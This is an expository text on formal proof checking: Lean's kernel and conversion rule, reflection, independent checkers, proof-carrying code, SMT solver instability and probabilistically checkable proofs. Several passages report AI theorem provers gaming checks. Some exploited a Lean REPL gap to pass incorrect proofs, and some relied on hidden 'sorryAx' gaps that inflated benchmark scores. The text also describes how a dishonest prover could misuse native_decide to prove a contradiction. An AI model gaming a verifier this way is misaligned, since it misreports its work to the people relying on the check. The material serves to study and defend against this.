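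Even a correct encoding doesn't help if the solver misreads its input. Philipp found that Sundance, a solver for program verification, ignored commands to discard earlier assumptions. Given a file whose only contradiction involved a discarded assumption, it reported that the problem was unsatisfiable and produced a proof. The verified checker accepted this proof, which was a valid refutation of the wrong problem. To prevent this, the checker has to read the original input itself and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions still in force.

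## When a short proof takes long to check

Hints make a SAT certificate longer but quicker to check, because they save the checker a search. Lean's logic also allows a proof to be shorter but slower to check, by leaving out a long calculation that the kernel then has to carry out.

### Equal by computation

Lean's logic is a dependent type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type. Under the conversion rule, a term of type T also has type T′ if T and T′ compute to the same form. A proof of P(2 + 2) is therefore a proof of P(4), with no further step. The term `rfl` proves x = x for any x, and the kernel also accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 because both sides compute to 4.

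The kernel does ordinary arithmetic on written-out numbers with a fast library, so we need a function of our own to see what this rule can cost:

```
def rep (f : Nat → Nat) : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     x => x
  | n + 1, x => f (rep f n x)

def A : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0     => fun n => n + 1
  | m + 1 => fun n => rep (A m) (n + 1) 1

theorem small : A 3 3 = 61 := by decide +kernel
```

Here `rep f n x` applies f to x n times. `A 0` adds 1, and each later function starts from 1 and applies the previous function n + 1 times. `A` is a form of the Ackermann function. A 1 n is n + 2, A 2 n is 2n + 3 and A 3 n is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. The tactic `decide` turns a yes-or-no question into a program and proves the statement if the program returns "true". The option `+kernel` has the kernel run the program.

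The same 17-character proof, `by decide +kernel`, works for every statement in this table. The right-hand column shows how many times the program adds 1 in the line for `A 0` if it evaluates arguments first and doesn't store earlier results.

| Statement | Additions |
|---|---|
| A 2 3 = 9 | 20 |
| A 3 3 = 61 | 1,188 |
| A 4 1 = 65533 | 1,431,459,240 |
| A 4 2 = 2^65536 − 3 | about 2^131,070 |

A kernel that stores results needs far fewer additions. But these definitions can only produce a larger number by adding 1 to a smaller one, so checking the last statement still takes nearly 2^65,536 additions, more than any computer could ever perform.

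A longer proof of the last statement is easy to check. It starts by proving the formula for A 3 n by induction. Since A 4 2 is A 3 (A 3 (A 3 1)), applying the formula three times gives 13, then 65,533, then 2^65,536 − 3. The whole proof takes a few dozen lines at most, and the kernel never has to count anything.

### Statman's theorem

No kernel can always compare two expressions quickly, even if it avoids computing either of them in full. Richard Statman showed this in *The Typed λ-Calculus Is Not Elementary Recursive* (1979). The typed lambda calculus is a minimal programming language that has only functions, each with a type, and in which every program stops. He proved that no algorithm can decide whether two of its terms compute to the same result within a time bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height in the length of the terms.

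Short terms can lead to long computations. Let **2** be the function that takes f and returns "apply f twice". Then **2 2** means "apply four times", **2 2 2** means "apply 16 times" and **2 2 2 2** means "apply 65,536 times". k copies of **2** give a tower of k 2s. The type of each copy is roughly twice as long as the type of the copy to its right, but the tower grows far faster than the types do.

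Large results alone don't prove the theorem, since one can sometimes compare two huge objects without writing them out. Statman ruled out a general shortcut of this kind by translating another problem into lambda terms, that of deciding statements about truth values, sets of truth values, sets of those sets and so on. Albert Meyer had already shown that the running time of every method for this problem grows as a tower of exponentials of unbounded height.

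Lean's conversion rule includes this problem, so no polynomial, and no tower of exponentials of fixed height, bounds the kernel's running time in terms of the length of a proof. Cook and Reckhow's link between symbols and time assumed a polynomial-time checker, which a kernel with this rule is not. The proof assistant HOL Light restores the link by writing every step of a computation into the proof as an inference, which makes the proof at least as long as the computation.

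Statman's theorem is about the worst case, and most proofs are far from it. Lean also treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so its kernel rarely has to compute with proofs. The kernel can leave the lemmas in place and avoid the enormous growth that removing cuts would cause.

### Proof by reflection

The conversion rule is useful because it lets a program replace a long derivation. Suppose we define "even" by two rules: 0 is even, and n + 2 is even whenever n is. A proof from these rules that 1,048,576 is even uses the second rule 524,288 times. Alternatively, we can write a program that returns "true" when the remainder after division by 2 is zero, and prove once that whenever it returns "true", the number is even. The proof for 1,048,576 then applies this theorem once and uses `rfl` to show that the program returns "true".

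Proof by reflection can use any certificate checker, as long as someone has proved that it accepts only certificates of true claims. Reflection adds nothing to the trusted base, because the checker's soundness is a theorem and the kernel itself runs the checker. Georges Gonthier used the method in Coq to prove the four colour theorem, where the program had to handle 633 configurations of regions on a map.

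The kernel may need a long time to check a short proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a Lean proof that a just-in-time compilation engine is correct down to the machine code. The development has about 485,000 lines of Lean. One check, made with `decide +kernel`, takes about 80 seconds to confirm that the executable file matches the bytes that the proof is about.

Larger searches can be impractical to check in the kernel. A covering code of radius r is a set of words such that every word of the same length differs from some word in the set in at most r places. A direct check that a given set is such a code for words of length 13 over a three-letter alphabet has to go through all 1,594,323 words. According to *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026), such finite checks can take hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory in the kernel.

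### What native_decide adds to the trusted base

The kernel computes by rewriting expressions, which is much slower than running machine code. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the program and runs it. If the answer is "true", the tactic adds an axiom that records the answer, so the kernel doesn't have to compute it.

Like Szeider's imported certificates, `native_decide` requires trusting Lean's compiler and runtime. For speed, Lean also lets a programmer attach a separate compiled implementation to a definition without proving that the two agree. A dishonest prover could define a value as "false", attach compiled code that returns "true", and use `native_decide` to prove a contradiction. The tactic is therefore a poor choice for unreviewed AI-written proofs, unless someone controls which compiled code it may run.

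Since 1976, people have known how to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications of entries instead of the usual 27. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, 2026) proves that 22 are not enough when the entries are 0 and 1 with arithmetic modulo 2. The proof lists 75,327,600 sets of candidate factors, up to symmetry, and shows that none of them extends to a valid method. The searches produce certificates, which checkers written in Lean and proved sound then verify.

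In one version of the formal proof, `native_decide` runs the largest checks and adds an axiom for each. In the other, the kernel runs every check, and the final theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first version also requires trusting compiled code, which matters because Tomar also reports that an out-of-date compiled library led Lean to accept a proof of "false".

### Import, elaboration and kernel time

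Lean's total running time on a file is mainly the time it takes to import the libraries the file uses, then elaborate the source into proof terms, and then have the kernel check those terms.

Importing a library takes nearly as long for a one-line proof as for a long one. Lean's developers (2024) reported that importing mathlib took 1.5 seconds in Lean 4, down from 10.6 seconds in Lean 3, because Lean 4 maps its compiled files straight into memory. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), a project in which AI agents wrote 59,340 lines of Lean, an import took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds when mathlib was already in memory and about 29 seconds when Lean had to load it from disk. Recompiling a file with heavy proofs took 6 to 14 seconds. A timing for a single short proof may therefore mostly measure the import.

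For a whole library, elaboration takes most of the time. In 2023, Lean's developers broke down the time needed to build mathlib as follows.

| Part of the build | Share |
|---|---|
| Finding which algebraic structures apply (typeclass inference) | 45% |
| Other tactics | 16% |
| Interpreting code | 13% |
| The simplifier | 11% |
| Import and compilation | 5% |
| Kernel | 4% |

Most of the rest was other elaboration. The build took about five hours on a single core in January 2024, so the kernel's 4% share would be about 12 minutes. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different dates, and both Lean and mathlib have changed since.

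The kernel's share should be larger in projects that rely on reflection. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) describes a Lean library of proofs about programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and measures elaboration and certificate checking separately. Its largest certificate took 279 seconds to check, spread over nine files. The slowest file to elaborate, which contained a proof about two calls to a token contract, took 139 seconds.

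Slow elaboration and a slow kernel check don't always go together. Annotations mark which definitions the elaborator should leave folded, but the kernel ignores them and may unfold a definition into an enormous term. A tactic can therefore succeed at once but produce a proof term that takes minutes to check. Lean has a debugging option that skips the kernel, so a user can tell which step is slow.

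In a large project, it is hard to attribute running time to a single proof. *Lean Refactor* (2026) gives running times for competition problems, where each proof has its own file. For research projects it uses heartbeats, because imports, neighbouring declarations and cached results affect the time measured for each proof. Parallel processing further complicates waiting time, since Lean can process proofs and run kernel checks in parallel, as Lean's developers (2026) describe in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline*.

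### Checking again with another kernel

An independent checker guards against bugs in Lean's own kernel. It reads an exported file that contains the finished terms and everything they depend on, so it has no tactics to run. The export can be much longer than the source. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a discussion thread about the benchmark of the same name, James Hanson points out that a basic fact about addition whose proof is just `rfl` has a 572-line export.

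The export of mathlib has 112.1 million lines. According to the arena's page *Test "mathlib"*, the checkers that accept it take between 63 seconds and 53.5 minutes. The checker nanoda takes 16 minutes, about half as long as the official kernel. Its developer, Chris Bailey, explains in Breitner's thread that nanoda does only one job and can use simpler data structures and memory management. He also suspects that its way of representing variables lets it reuse more cached results.

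The gaps are much larger on files that depend heavily on conversion. One test on Lean Kernel Arena is only 110.6 kilobytes long, but the official kernel takes 14 seconds to check it, about 370 times slower per byte than on mathlib. The checker nano-lean accepts the same file in just over a millisecond, 11,318 times faster. Such large differences are possible because checkers can differ in which definitions they unfold and in what order, and a bad choice can start a long, avoidable computation.

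Which checker is faster depends on what is being checked. The checker gruszka is 26 times faster than the official kernel on mathlib but a third slower on a test that multiplies matrices.

A second checker also adds less assurance if it shares code or design with the first. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one. It is written in Lean, can check all of mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official checker. But it follows the official kernel closely, and the arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* says that it probably shares some bugs with that kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". For untrusted proofs, Reservoir's *Comparator*, a tool for judging submissions, can run nanoda as well as the built-in kernel.

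### Faster checks that accept false proofs

An AI prover may try thousands of proofs or partial proofs for each theorem, so its developers have a strong reason to make each check fast. Some developers have used checks that skip the kernel or don't examine what a proof assumes.

Many provers use Lean through Lean REPL, a program that accepts one tactic at a time. Its older versions did not have the kernel check the terms that tactics built. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that their prover exploited this gap and found 12 incorrect proofs that passed. The theorems came from the validation set of MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition and undergraduate problems. One of the incorrect proofs used four tactics on a school algebra problem. Lean itself rejects it because the finished term still contains a hole.

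In April 2025, the REPL's developers closed the gap by having the kernel check the whole partial proof after every tactic. This repeats so much work that if each of 100 tactics adds a piece of the same size, the kernel checks 5,050 pieces in total instead of 100. The new check also rejected some correct proofs. When a proof splits into two branches, the REPL does not pass work done in one branch to the other, so a check in either branch always finds the other unfinished.

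Kripner and Straka instead have the kernel check only the piece that each tactic adds. The total work then grows in proportion to the proof's length, and the method also handles branches. They still run every final proof through ordinary Lean, so an error in the incremental check can waste a search but can't produce a false result.

A whole file can also compile while the proof still has a gap. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and many evaluations compile a proof and then scan the text for that word. But in some versions of Lean, the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful theorem, can leave a gap without the word appearing. With one extra line, Lean will list the axioms behind the theorem, and the gap will appear there as `sorryAx`.

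Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran this audit on every compiled proof from three provers. Their results on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems, include the following.

| Prover and method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
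| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 |

With tree search, DeepSeek's prover appeared to be ahead of Goedel's at both budgets, but it was well behind after the audit. Nearly half of its apparent successes at 128 attempts depended on `sorryAx`. The third prover, Kimina, lost no proofs in the audit. Bodla and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to tree search, although more searching gives a model that already produces such proofs more chances to do so.

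Large AI-written libraries now combine several checks. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, describe a 126,367-line library written entirely by AI agents. They build it with the kernel switched on and automatically confirm that 68 declarations use only standard axioms and that 228 contain no unproved steps. They also use Comparator to check that the main theorem matches a separately written statement.

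### Proofs whose length is their running time

Defining a proof's length as the time it takes to check also avoids the mismatch between length and time. Jason Gross and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to output the largest of K numbers, and wanted to prove that the networks reach at least a certain accuracy.

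Each proof by Gross and colleagues has the structure of a proof by reflection. It consists of a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, and a run of the program on the actual weights. The theorem is the same for every network, so they measured a proof's length by the computation in the run.

The most direct program tries every input, which gives an exact result. With 64 possible numbers in each of K = 4 positions, there are 16,777,216 inputs. With K = 10, there would be more than 10¹⁸. Shorter proofs use the explanation that the network attends most to the largest number and copies that number to its output. If the weights fit this explanation, a program can handle a large group of inputs at once by bounding the worst case in the group. The computation needed to check one such proof grows with the cube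 of the number of possible inputs in each position, while trying every input takes computation that grows at least with the Kth power of that number.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that shorter proofs tended to guarantee less accuracy, while explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. The main obstacle to a short proof with a strong guarantee was the part of the weights that the explanation didn't account for. These remainders look like noise and mostly cancel out in practice, but a short proof has no room for a detailed check of them. Its guarantee has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push towards a wrong answer, and these worst cases add up from one part of the network to the next.

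Later work extended the method to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Their proofs ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied the nonlinear layers that are hardest to summarise and aimed to compute a useful bound in time proportional to the number of parameters.

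A network that takes two permutations of five objects has only 14,400 possible inputs, so it can be tested on all of them without a proof. The proofs are more useful for testing an explanation of how the network works, because if the explanation leaves out something important, the guaranteed accuracy drops or the check takes longer. A large language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and nobody has an explanation of one that is complete enough to use instead.

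## Proof-carrying code: making the producer pay

Finding a proof usually takes far more work than checking it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed leaving the harder task to the program's supplier. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program is safe to run, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

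The receiving side, or consumer, first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure for turning any program into a formula, the rules that a proof may use, and a precondition, which is what the consumer guarantees when the program starts. The formula is called the verification condition, and if it is true, the program is safe. The producer writes the program, proves its verification condition, and sends the machine code together with the proof. The consumer then recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof is a valid proof of that formula. If it is, the consumer runs the code with no further safety checks.

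Suppose an operating system keeps a table in which each user has a tag and a data word. Users may install code that reads both of their own words, but this code may change the data word only if the tag is not 0. The code starts with the address of the tag in a register called r0, and the data word is 8 bytes further on. Necula and Lee give a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the data word when the policy allows it. To compute the verification condition, the consumer works backwards through the instructions. Each instruction that reads memory adds the requirement that its address is readable, and each one that writes adds the requirement that its address is writable. The result is that whenever the precondition holds,

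- r0 + 8 is readable,
- r0 + 8 − 8 is readable, and
- if the word at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0, then r0 + 8 is writable.

The expression r0 + 8 − 8 appears because the program finds the tag by counting back from the data word. The proof shows that the expression equals r0, and the rest follows from the precondition. Checking this proof took 1.4 milliseconds.

If somebody changes the program so that it writes to r0 + 16, the new verification condition requires that address to be writable. The precondition doesn't imply this, so the check fails whatever proof comes with the code. A changed program that still passes the check is still safe. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee, because it shows who supplied a program but not what the program does.

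The scheme therefore works just as well when the producer is a careless programmer, an attacker or an AI system. It also prevents a prover from substituting an easier theorem, because the consumer derives the statement to be proved from the code and its own policy. Policies can cover more than memory. Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* describes one that forbids a program to send data over the network after it has read a local file. But the proof covers only what the policy specifies, so a program that satisfies a memory policy can still compute the wrong answer.

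### The packet filter experiments

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets an application receives. They wrote four in assembly language and measured them on a 175-megahertz computer.

| The filter accepts | Instructions | File with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for the check (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
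| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Producing one took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover worked unaided, thousands of times longer than checking it. Necula and Lee called their prover "admittedly a toy", and when it could not complete a proof, a programmer had to supply facts about arithmetic.

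The consumer recovers the milliseconds it spends on the proof because the code runs without safety checks. The filters ran about ten times faster than equivalent ones for the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks it as it runs. They were about 25% faster than filters protected by Software Fault Isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent on the proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 when compared with Software Fault Isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so this took about one second and 28 seconds, respectively.

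None of the four filters contains a loop. A loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point in the loop. Necula and Lee had to write invariants by hand, which they did for a 39-instruction checksum routine. Its file was 1,610 bytes long, the check took 3.6 milliseconds, and the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version. Necula later acknowledged that proof-carrying code doesn't make proofs easier to find. It moves the work to the producer, who can be expected to have more computing power and to know better why the code is safe.

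### Why the early proofs were large

Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a language in which checking a proof means checking the type of an expression. The basic checker took only about five pages of C. But an LF proof includes every formula to which a rule applies. In Necula's example, a proof of F → (F ∧ F) contains six copies of F, although the theorem has only three. If F has 1,000 symbols, these copies alone take up 6,000 symbols. If the conjunction has 100 copies of F instead of two, the proof contains between roughly 660 and 5,000 copies, depending on how the brackets group them.

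*Efficient Representation and Validation of Proofs* (Necula and Lee, 1998) introduced an implicit version of LF that replaces most of these copies with placeholders. The checker fills them in by comparing the theorem with the conclusion of each rule. The rule for proving an implication has a conclusion of the form P → R, so for F → (F ∧ F) the checker sets P to F and R to F ∧ F. It takes these formulas from a verification condition that it computed itself, so it doesn't have to check that they are well formed. The proof becomes shorter and faster to check.

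Placeholders remove repeated formulas but not repeated steps. The producer can reduce those with lemmas or invariants. When a program branches, its verification condition covers both branches, and each includes the condition for everything that follows. Twenty successive branches that each rejoin the main path can therefore produce 2²⁰ copies of the condition for the last part of the program. An invariant at each point where branches rejoin splits the program into pieces with separate, short proofs. Necula and Lee suggested adding such invariants even where there is no loop.

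Published figures for the resulting sizes differ. Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, put Necula's implicit proofs at about four times the size of the program. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* gives 10% to 40% of the code size for Java programs, with an expected reduction to between 5% and 10% under a new representation.

### Replacing the proof with a string of bits

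A checker that can search for proofs doesn't need to receive one. Wu and colleagues point out that the producer could in principle send a single bit meaning that a proof exists. But the checker would then have to do the whole search itself.

Necula and S. P. Rahul found a compromise called oracle-based checking. The consumer runs a simple theorem prover that starts from the verification condition and looks for rules that could prove it. Each rule leads to new goals, and several rules may fit the same goal. The producer has found a proof, so it can send a string of bits, the oracle, that selects the right rule each time. Choosing between two rules takes one bit, and no bits are needed where only one rule fits. A proof with 40 two-way choices therefore takes 40 bits, or 5 bytes, while a search without them might have to try 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion.

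The consumer doesn't have to trust the oracle, because a wrong bit makes the prover try a path that fails. Unlike LRAT hints, which lengthen a certificate, an oracle is shorter than the proof it replaces, because it leaves out everything the checker can work out from the rules and the goal.

*Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) reports that for type safety of compiled Java programs, oracles were 15% of the size of the machine code and less than a tenth of the size of the proofs. This implies that the proofs were larger than the code, which fits the estimate by Wu and colleagues better than the 10% to 40% in the Java paper. The method worked on programs of up to 100,000 lines. It is well suited to proofs of type safety because they are long but mathematically shallow, so few steps require a real choice.

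Wu and colleagues give a similar ratio, about one eighth, but call it somewhat misleading. The figure leaves out the class files, which the Java system also sent and which describe the types of every method's inputs and results.

The file is smaller, but the checker has to do more work for each bit it reads, because it must match goals against rules and rebuild formulas that a full proof would have spelled out. Steps that take up no space in the oracle still add to the checking time. The prover and its rules also become part of the trusted base.

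### Foundational proof-carrying code

The trusted base was already large. Wu and colleagues counted about 26,000 lines in Necula's system, including 23,000 for the program that computes verification conditions and 700 for the typing rules. A mistake in any of these could let an unsafe program through, and Christopher League and colleagues had found that one of the typing rules was unsound.

Foundational proof-carrying code, which Andrew Appel proposed, removes both of these parts from the trusted base. The producer proves safety directly from the axioms of logic and arithmetic and a description of what each machine instruction does. Typing rules become lemmas that need proofs. In a prototype for Sparc processors, the trusted base shrank to 2,668 lines, of which 803 were the proof checker and 1,465 described the processor's instructions. But a proof could be about 1,000 times as large as the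 program, even when stored as a DAG.

Wu and colleagues then made the per-program data much smaller while adding only 366 lines to the trusted base. The producer sends a type checker written as a set of logical rules, together with a proof that each rule is sound. The consumer checks these proofs once and then runs the type checker on every program it receives. This is a form of proof by reflection. The supporting definitions and proofs take up about 100,000 lines, but the consumer needs to check them again only when the producer's compiler changes substantially.

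For each program, the producer then sends only a hint containing type annotations and similar information. The hint has about 30 tokens per machine instruction, compared with two per instruction in the program itself. Checking a 1,816-instruction program took 2.19 seconds on a 2.2-gigahertz computer. A commercial Prolog system ran the same rules in 0.43 seconds, but using it would have added its compiler and interpreter to the trusted base.

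### Verified programs without stored proofs

People and AI systems that write verified software today often use Dafny or Verus. Code written for these tools includes loop invariants and specifications of what each function requires and guarantees. The tool computes verification conditions much as in proof-carrying code, then passes each one to an SMT solver, a program that combines SAT solving with reasoning about arithmetic, equality and quantifiers. If the solver finds that the negation of a condition is unsatisfiable, the tool accepts the condition.

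A language model that writes a Dafny program therefore has to supply the code, the invariants and sometimes intermediate assertions, and the consumer does the rest of the proving. According to *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026), program verifiers don't check the proofs that solvers can produce, so anyone who wants to confirm the result has to repeat the search and trust the solver. Z3, the solver these tools mainly use, has 519,367 lines of code, about 20 times as many as the trusted base that Wu and colleagues wanted to shrink. In Lean, by contrast, the kernel can recheck a finished proof term without repeating the search.

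The search is hard to predict because verification conditions contain many statements about all values of some kind, such as all numbers or all vectors. The solver has to choose which instances to use from infinitely many. Shah and colleagues describe a short Verus function that finds an upper bound for a list of integers. To show that one step of the loop preserves the invariant, a person needs to apply the invariant to only one position in the list. The solver has to find that instance by rules of thumb, starting from a file of about 6,000 lines, most of it general axioms about vectors and other standard constructs. Renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions can change which instances it tries first.

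Users notice this as sudden changes in running time. *Formal Verification of the Ethereum 2.0 Beacon Chain* (2021) describes a Dafny project that took 16 person-months, and reports that one harmless-looking line of proof could make verification much slower or much faster. Dafny also can't prove some obvious facts without help. *Dissect-and-Restore* (2025), on AI-based verification of Dafny code, gives the example of proving that a set B has more elements than its proper subset A. Dafny can't do this until someone adds the assertion that removing B's elements from A leaves nothing.

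*Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) measured the effect on 60,000 variants of solver queries. The variants of each query differed only in the order of their assertions, so they all had the same answer. The paper called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as their average, with 95% confidence. If some variants of a query exceeded the 20-minute limit, the query instead counted as unstable when the share that finished in time was clearly between 5% and 95%.

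Bounded model checking looks for errors within a limited number of program steps, and symbolic execution follows a program's possible paths with unknowns in place of inputs. The hard queries are those that Z3 or another solver, cvc5, had timed out on.

| Source of queries | Average time (s) | Variants finished | Unstable queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic execution, random sample | 1 | 100% | 0% |
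| Bounded model checking, random sample | 72 | 95% | 8% |
| Bounded model checking, hard queries | 751 | 43% | 29% |

Among queries whose variants all finished, slower ones also tended to vary more. Some original queries took nearly 16 minutes, while a reordered version took almost no time. These queries didn't come from Dafny or Verus, so the percentages may not apply to those tools, but both depend on the same kind of solver.

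Small failure rates add up in a large program. If a harmless edit gives each of 1,000 verification conditions an independent 0.1% chance of timing out, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. AI-written code may be especially prone to these timeouts, because a model that keeps editing until the verifier accepts its program can stop at a version that passed only because the solver happened to try the right instances early.

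Storing the solver's proof would let later users skip the search, but many solvers find fewer proofs when they have to record them. Shah and colleagues tested this on queries from existing verified projects, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. They also tested their own solver, Sundance, in which Philipp found the bug with discarded assumptions.

| Solver | Verus | Dafny | F\* |
|---|---|---|---|
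| Z3, no proofs | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Z3, with proofs | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
| cvc5, with proofs | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Sundance, with proofs | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |

Writing proofs stopped Z3 from solving nearly a third of the Dafny queries but had almost no effect on F\*. The comparison favours Z3, because its users had already verified all these projects with it and would have rewritten any query it couldn't solve. Sundance has only 13,612 lines of code and always writes a proof, in an extension of the DRAT format. Recording the proof doesn't change its search, because the parts of the solver already exchange clauses, which it can copy to a file.

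Shah and colleagues checked every proof that Sundance produced in these tests, and all passed except one, whose check timed out. Their checker can call other SMT solvers to confirm individual steps of arithmetic or equality reasoning. Those solvers then remain part of the trusted base, although they only handle small queries instead of the whole verification condition.

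## Checking a proof without reading all of it

Reading a few random lines of a proof is a nearly useless check, since a single error can invalidate the whole argument. If a million-line proof has one invalid line, a checker that reads 100 random lines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. Spot checks become reliable if the prover first rewrites the proof in a redundant form that spreads any error across a large part of the text.

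### Spreading one error over the whole text

Polynomials can turn a small change in a text into many changes in a longer version of it. Suppose a text consists of 1,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 999 takes these values at the points 1 to 1,000, and we can write out its values at 100,000 points instead. We do the arithmetic modulo a prime above 100,000 to keep the numbers small. If we change one of the original numbers, we get a different polynomial. The two polynomials agree at no more than 999 points, so the two long texts differ in at least 99,001 places, and comparing them at one random place has at least a 99% chance of revealing a difference.

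*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) applies this idea to formal proofs. It first describes an ordinary check of the proof as a colouring of a fixed graph in which only certain colours may be neighbours, so an invalid step produces a forbidden pair somewhere. It then extends the colours to a polynomial in several variables, which spreads the fault over most of the text. The checker has no correct copy to compare with, so it tests at random points whether the text behaves like such a polynomial and satisfies the equations for a valid colouring.

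For any ε > 0, the method rewrites a proof of length N in time N¹⁺ᵋ, and the checker then needs only (log N)^(O(1/ε)) steps. Such a bound, a fixed power of the logarithm, is called polylogarithmic. A smaller ε keeps the rewritten proof shorter but raises the bound on checking time. Take a proof of 10¹² bits, whose logarithm is about 40, and suppose that the constant hidden in the exponent is 1. With ε = 1/2, the rewritten proof could have 10¹⁸ bits, and checking it would take 1,600 steps. With ε = 1/10, it would be only 16 times as long as the original, but the bound on checking time would be 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶ steps, which is more than reading the original would take.

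The theorem also has to be written in an error-correcting code. A checker this fast can't read a long statement in full, so it might otherwise accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. In return, only the small checker has to be reliable. Babai and colleagues imagine one trustworthy PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable software and untested hardware.

### The PCP theorem

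A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is one that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen positions. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved that the number of positions can be constant, however long the proof is. This result, the PCP theorem, applies to every problem in NP (those whose "yes" answers have short certificates), including Gödel's question of whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols.

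For each such problem, there is a checker that reads the question, flips a coin on the order of log n times, and then reads a fixed number of bits of the rewritten proof. If the answer is "yes", some proof makes the checker accept every time. If the answer is "no", the checker rejects with probability at least 1/2, whatever text the prover supplies. The rewritten proof is at most polynomially longer than an ordinary one.

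A single check with an error rate of 1/2 is unreliable, but the error rate falls quickly when the checker repeats the test with new coin flips. The table gives the largest possible chance of accepting a false claim for one test that rejects false claims half the time and another that rejects them a quarter of the time.

| Number of tests | Each rejects with probability 1/2 | Each rejects with probability 1/4 |
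|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 5.6% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |

These probabilities come from the checker's coin flips, so a prover can't improve its chances by choosing a particularly misleading false claim. But the prover must commit to the text before it learns the coin flips. Otherwise it could fill in the few positions the checker will read and leave the rest as nonsense.

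### Succinct arguments

The rewritten proof is longer than the original, and somebody has to store it where the checker can look up any position. If the prover keeps it and only answers the checker's questions, a dishonest prover can adapt each answer to the questions asked so far.

Joe Kilian solved this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. The prover hashes the rewritten proof in pairs of symbols, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains. It sends this hash first, which commits it to the whole text. The verifier then picks random positions, and the prover sends the symbol at each one along with the hashes that connect it to the first message. For a text of 2⁴⁰ symbols, each position comes with 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes if a hash has 32 bytes.

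Silvio Micali removed the conversation by using a hash to pick the positions, so the prover can produce the entire message alone. According to Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs*, every computation then has a short certificate of correctness. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) traces today's practical systems, called SNARGs or SNARKs, back to Kilian and Micali.

Cryptographers call these systems arguments, and reserve the word "proof" for systems that even a prover with unlimited computing power can't cheat. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) studies proofs of this stronger kind, in which a server runs a computation for a client and convinces it of the result by exchanging messages with it. The server's work is polynomial and the client's is nearly linear in the length of the input. In both kinds of system, the prover must do the whole computation,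 plus extra work to make it checkable.

### Proving that a Lean proof exists without showing it

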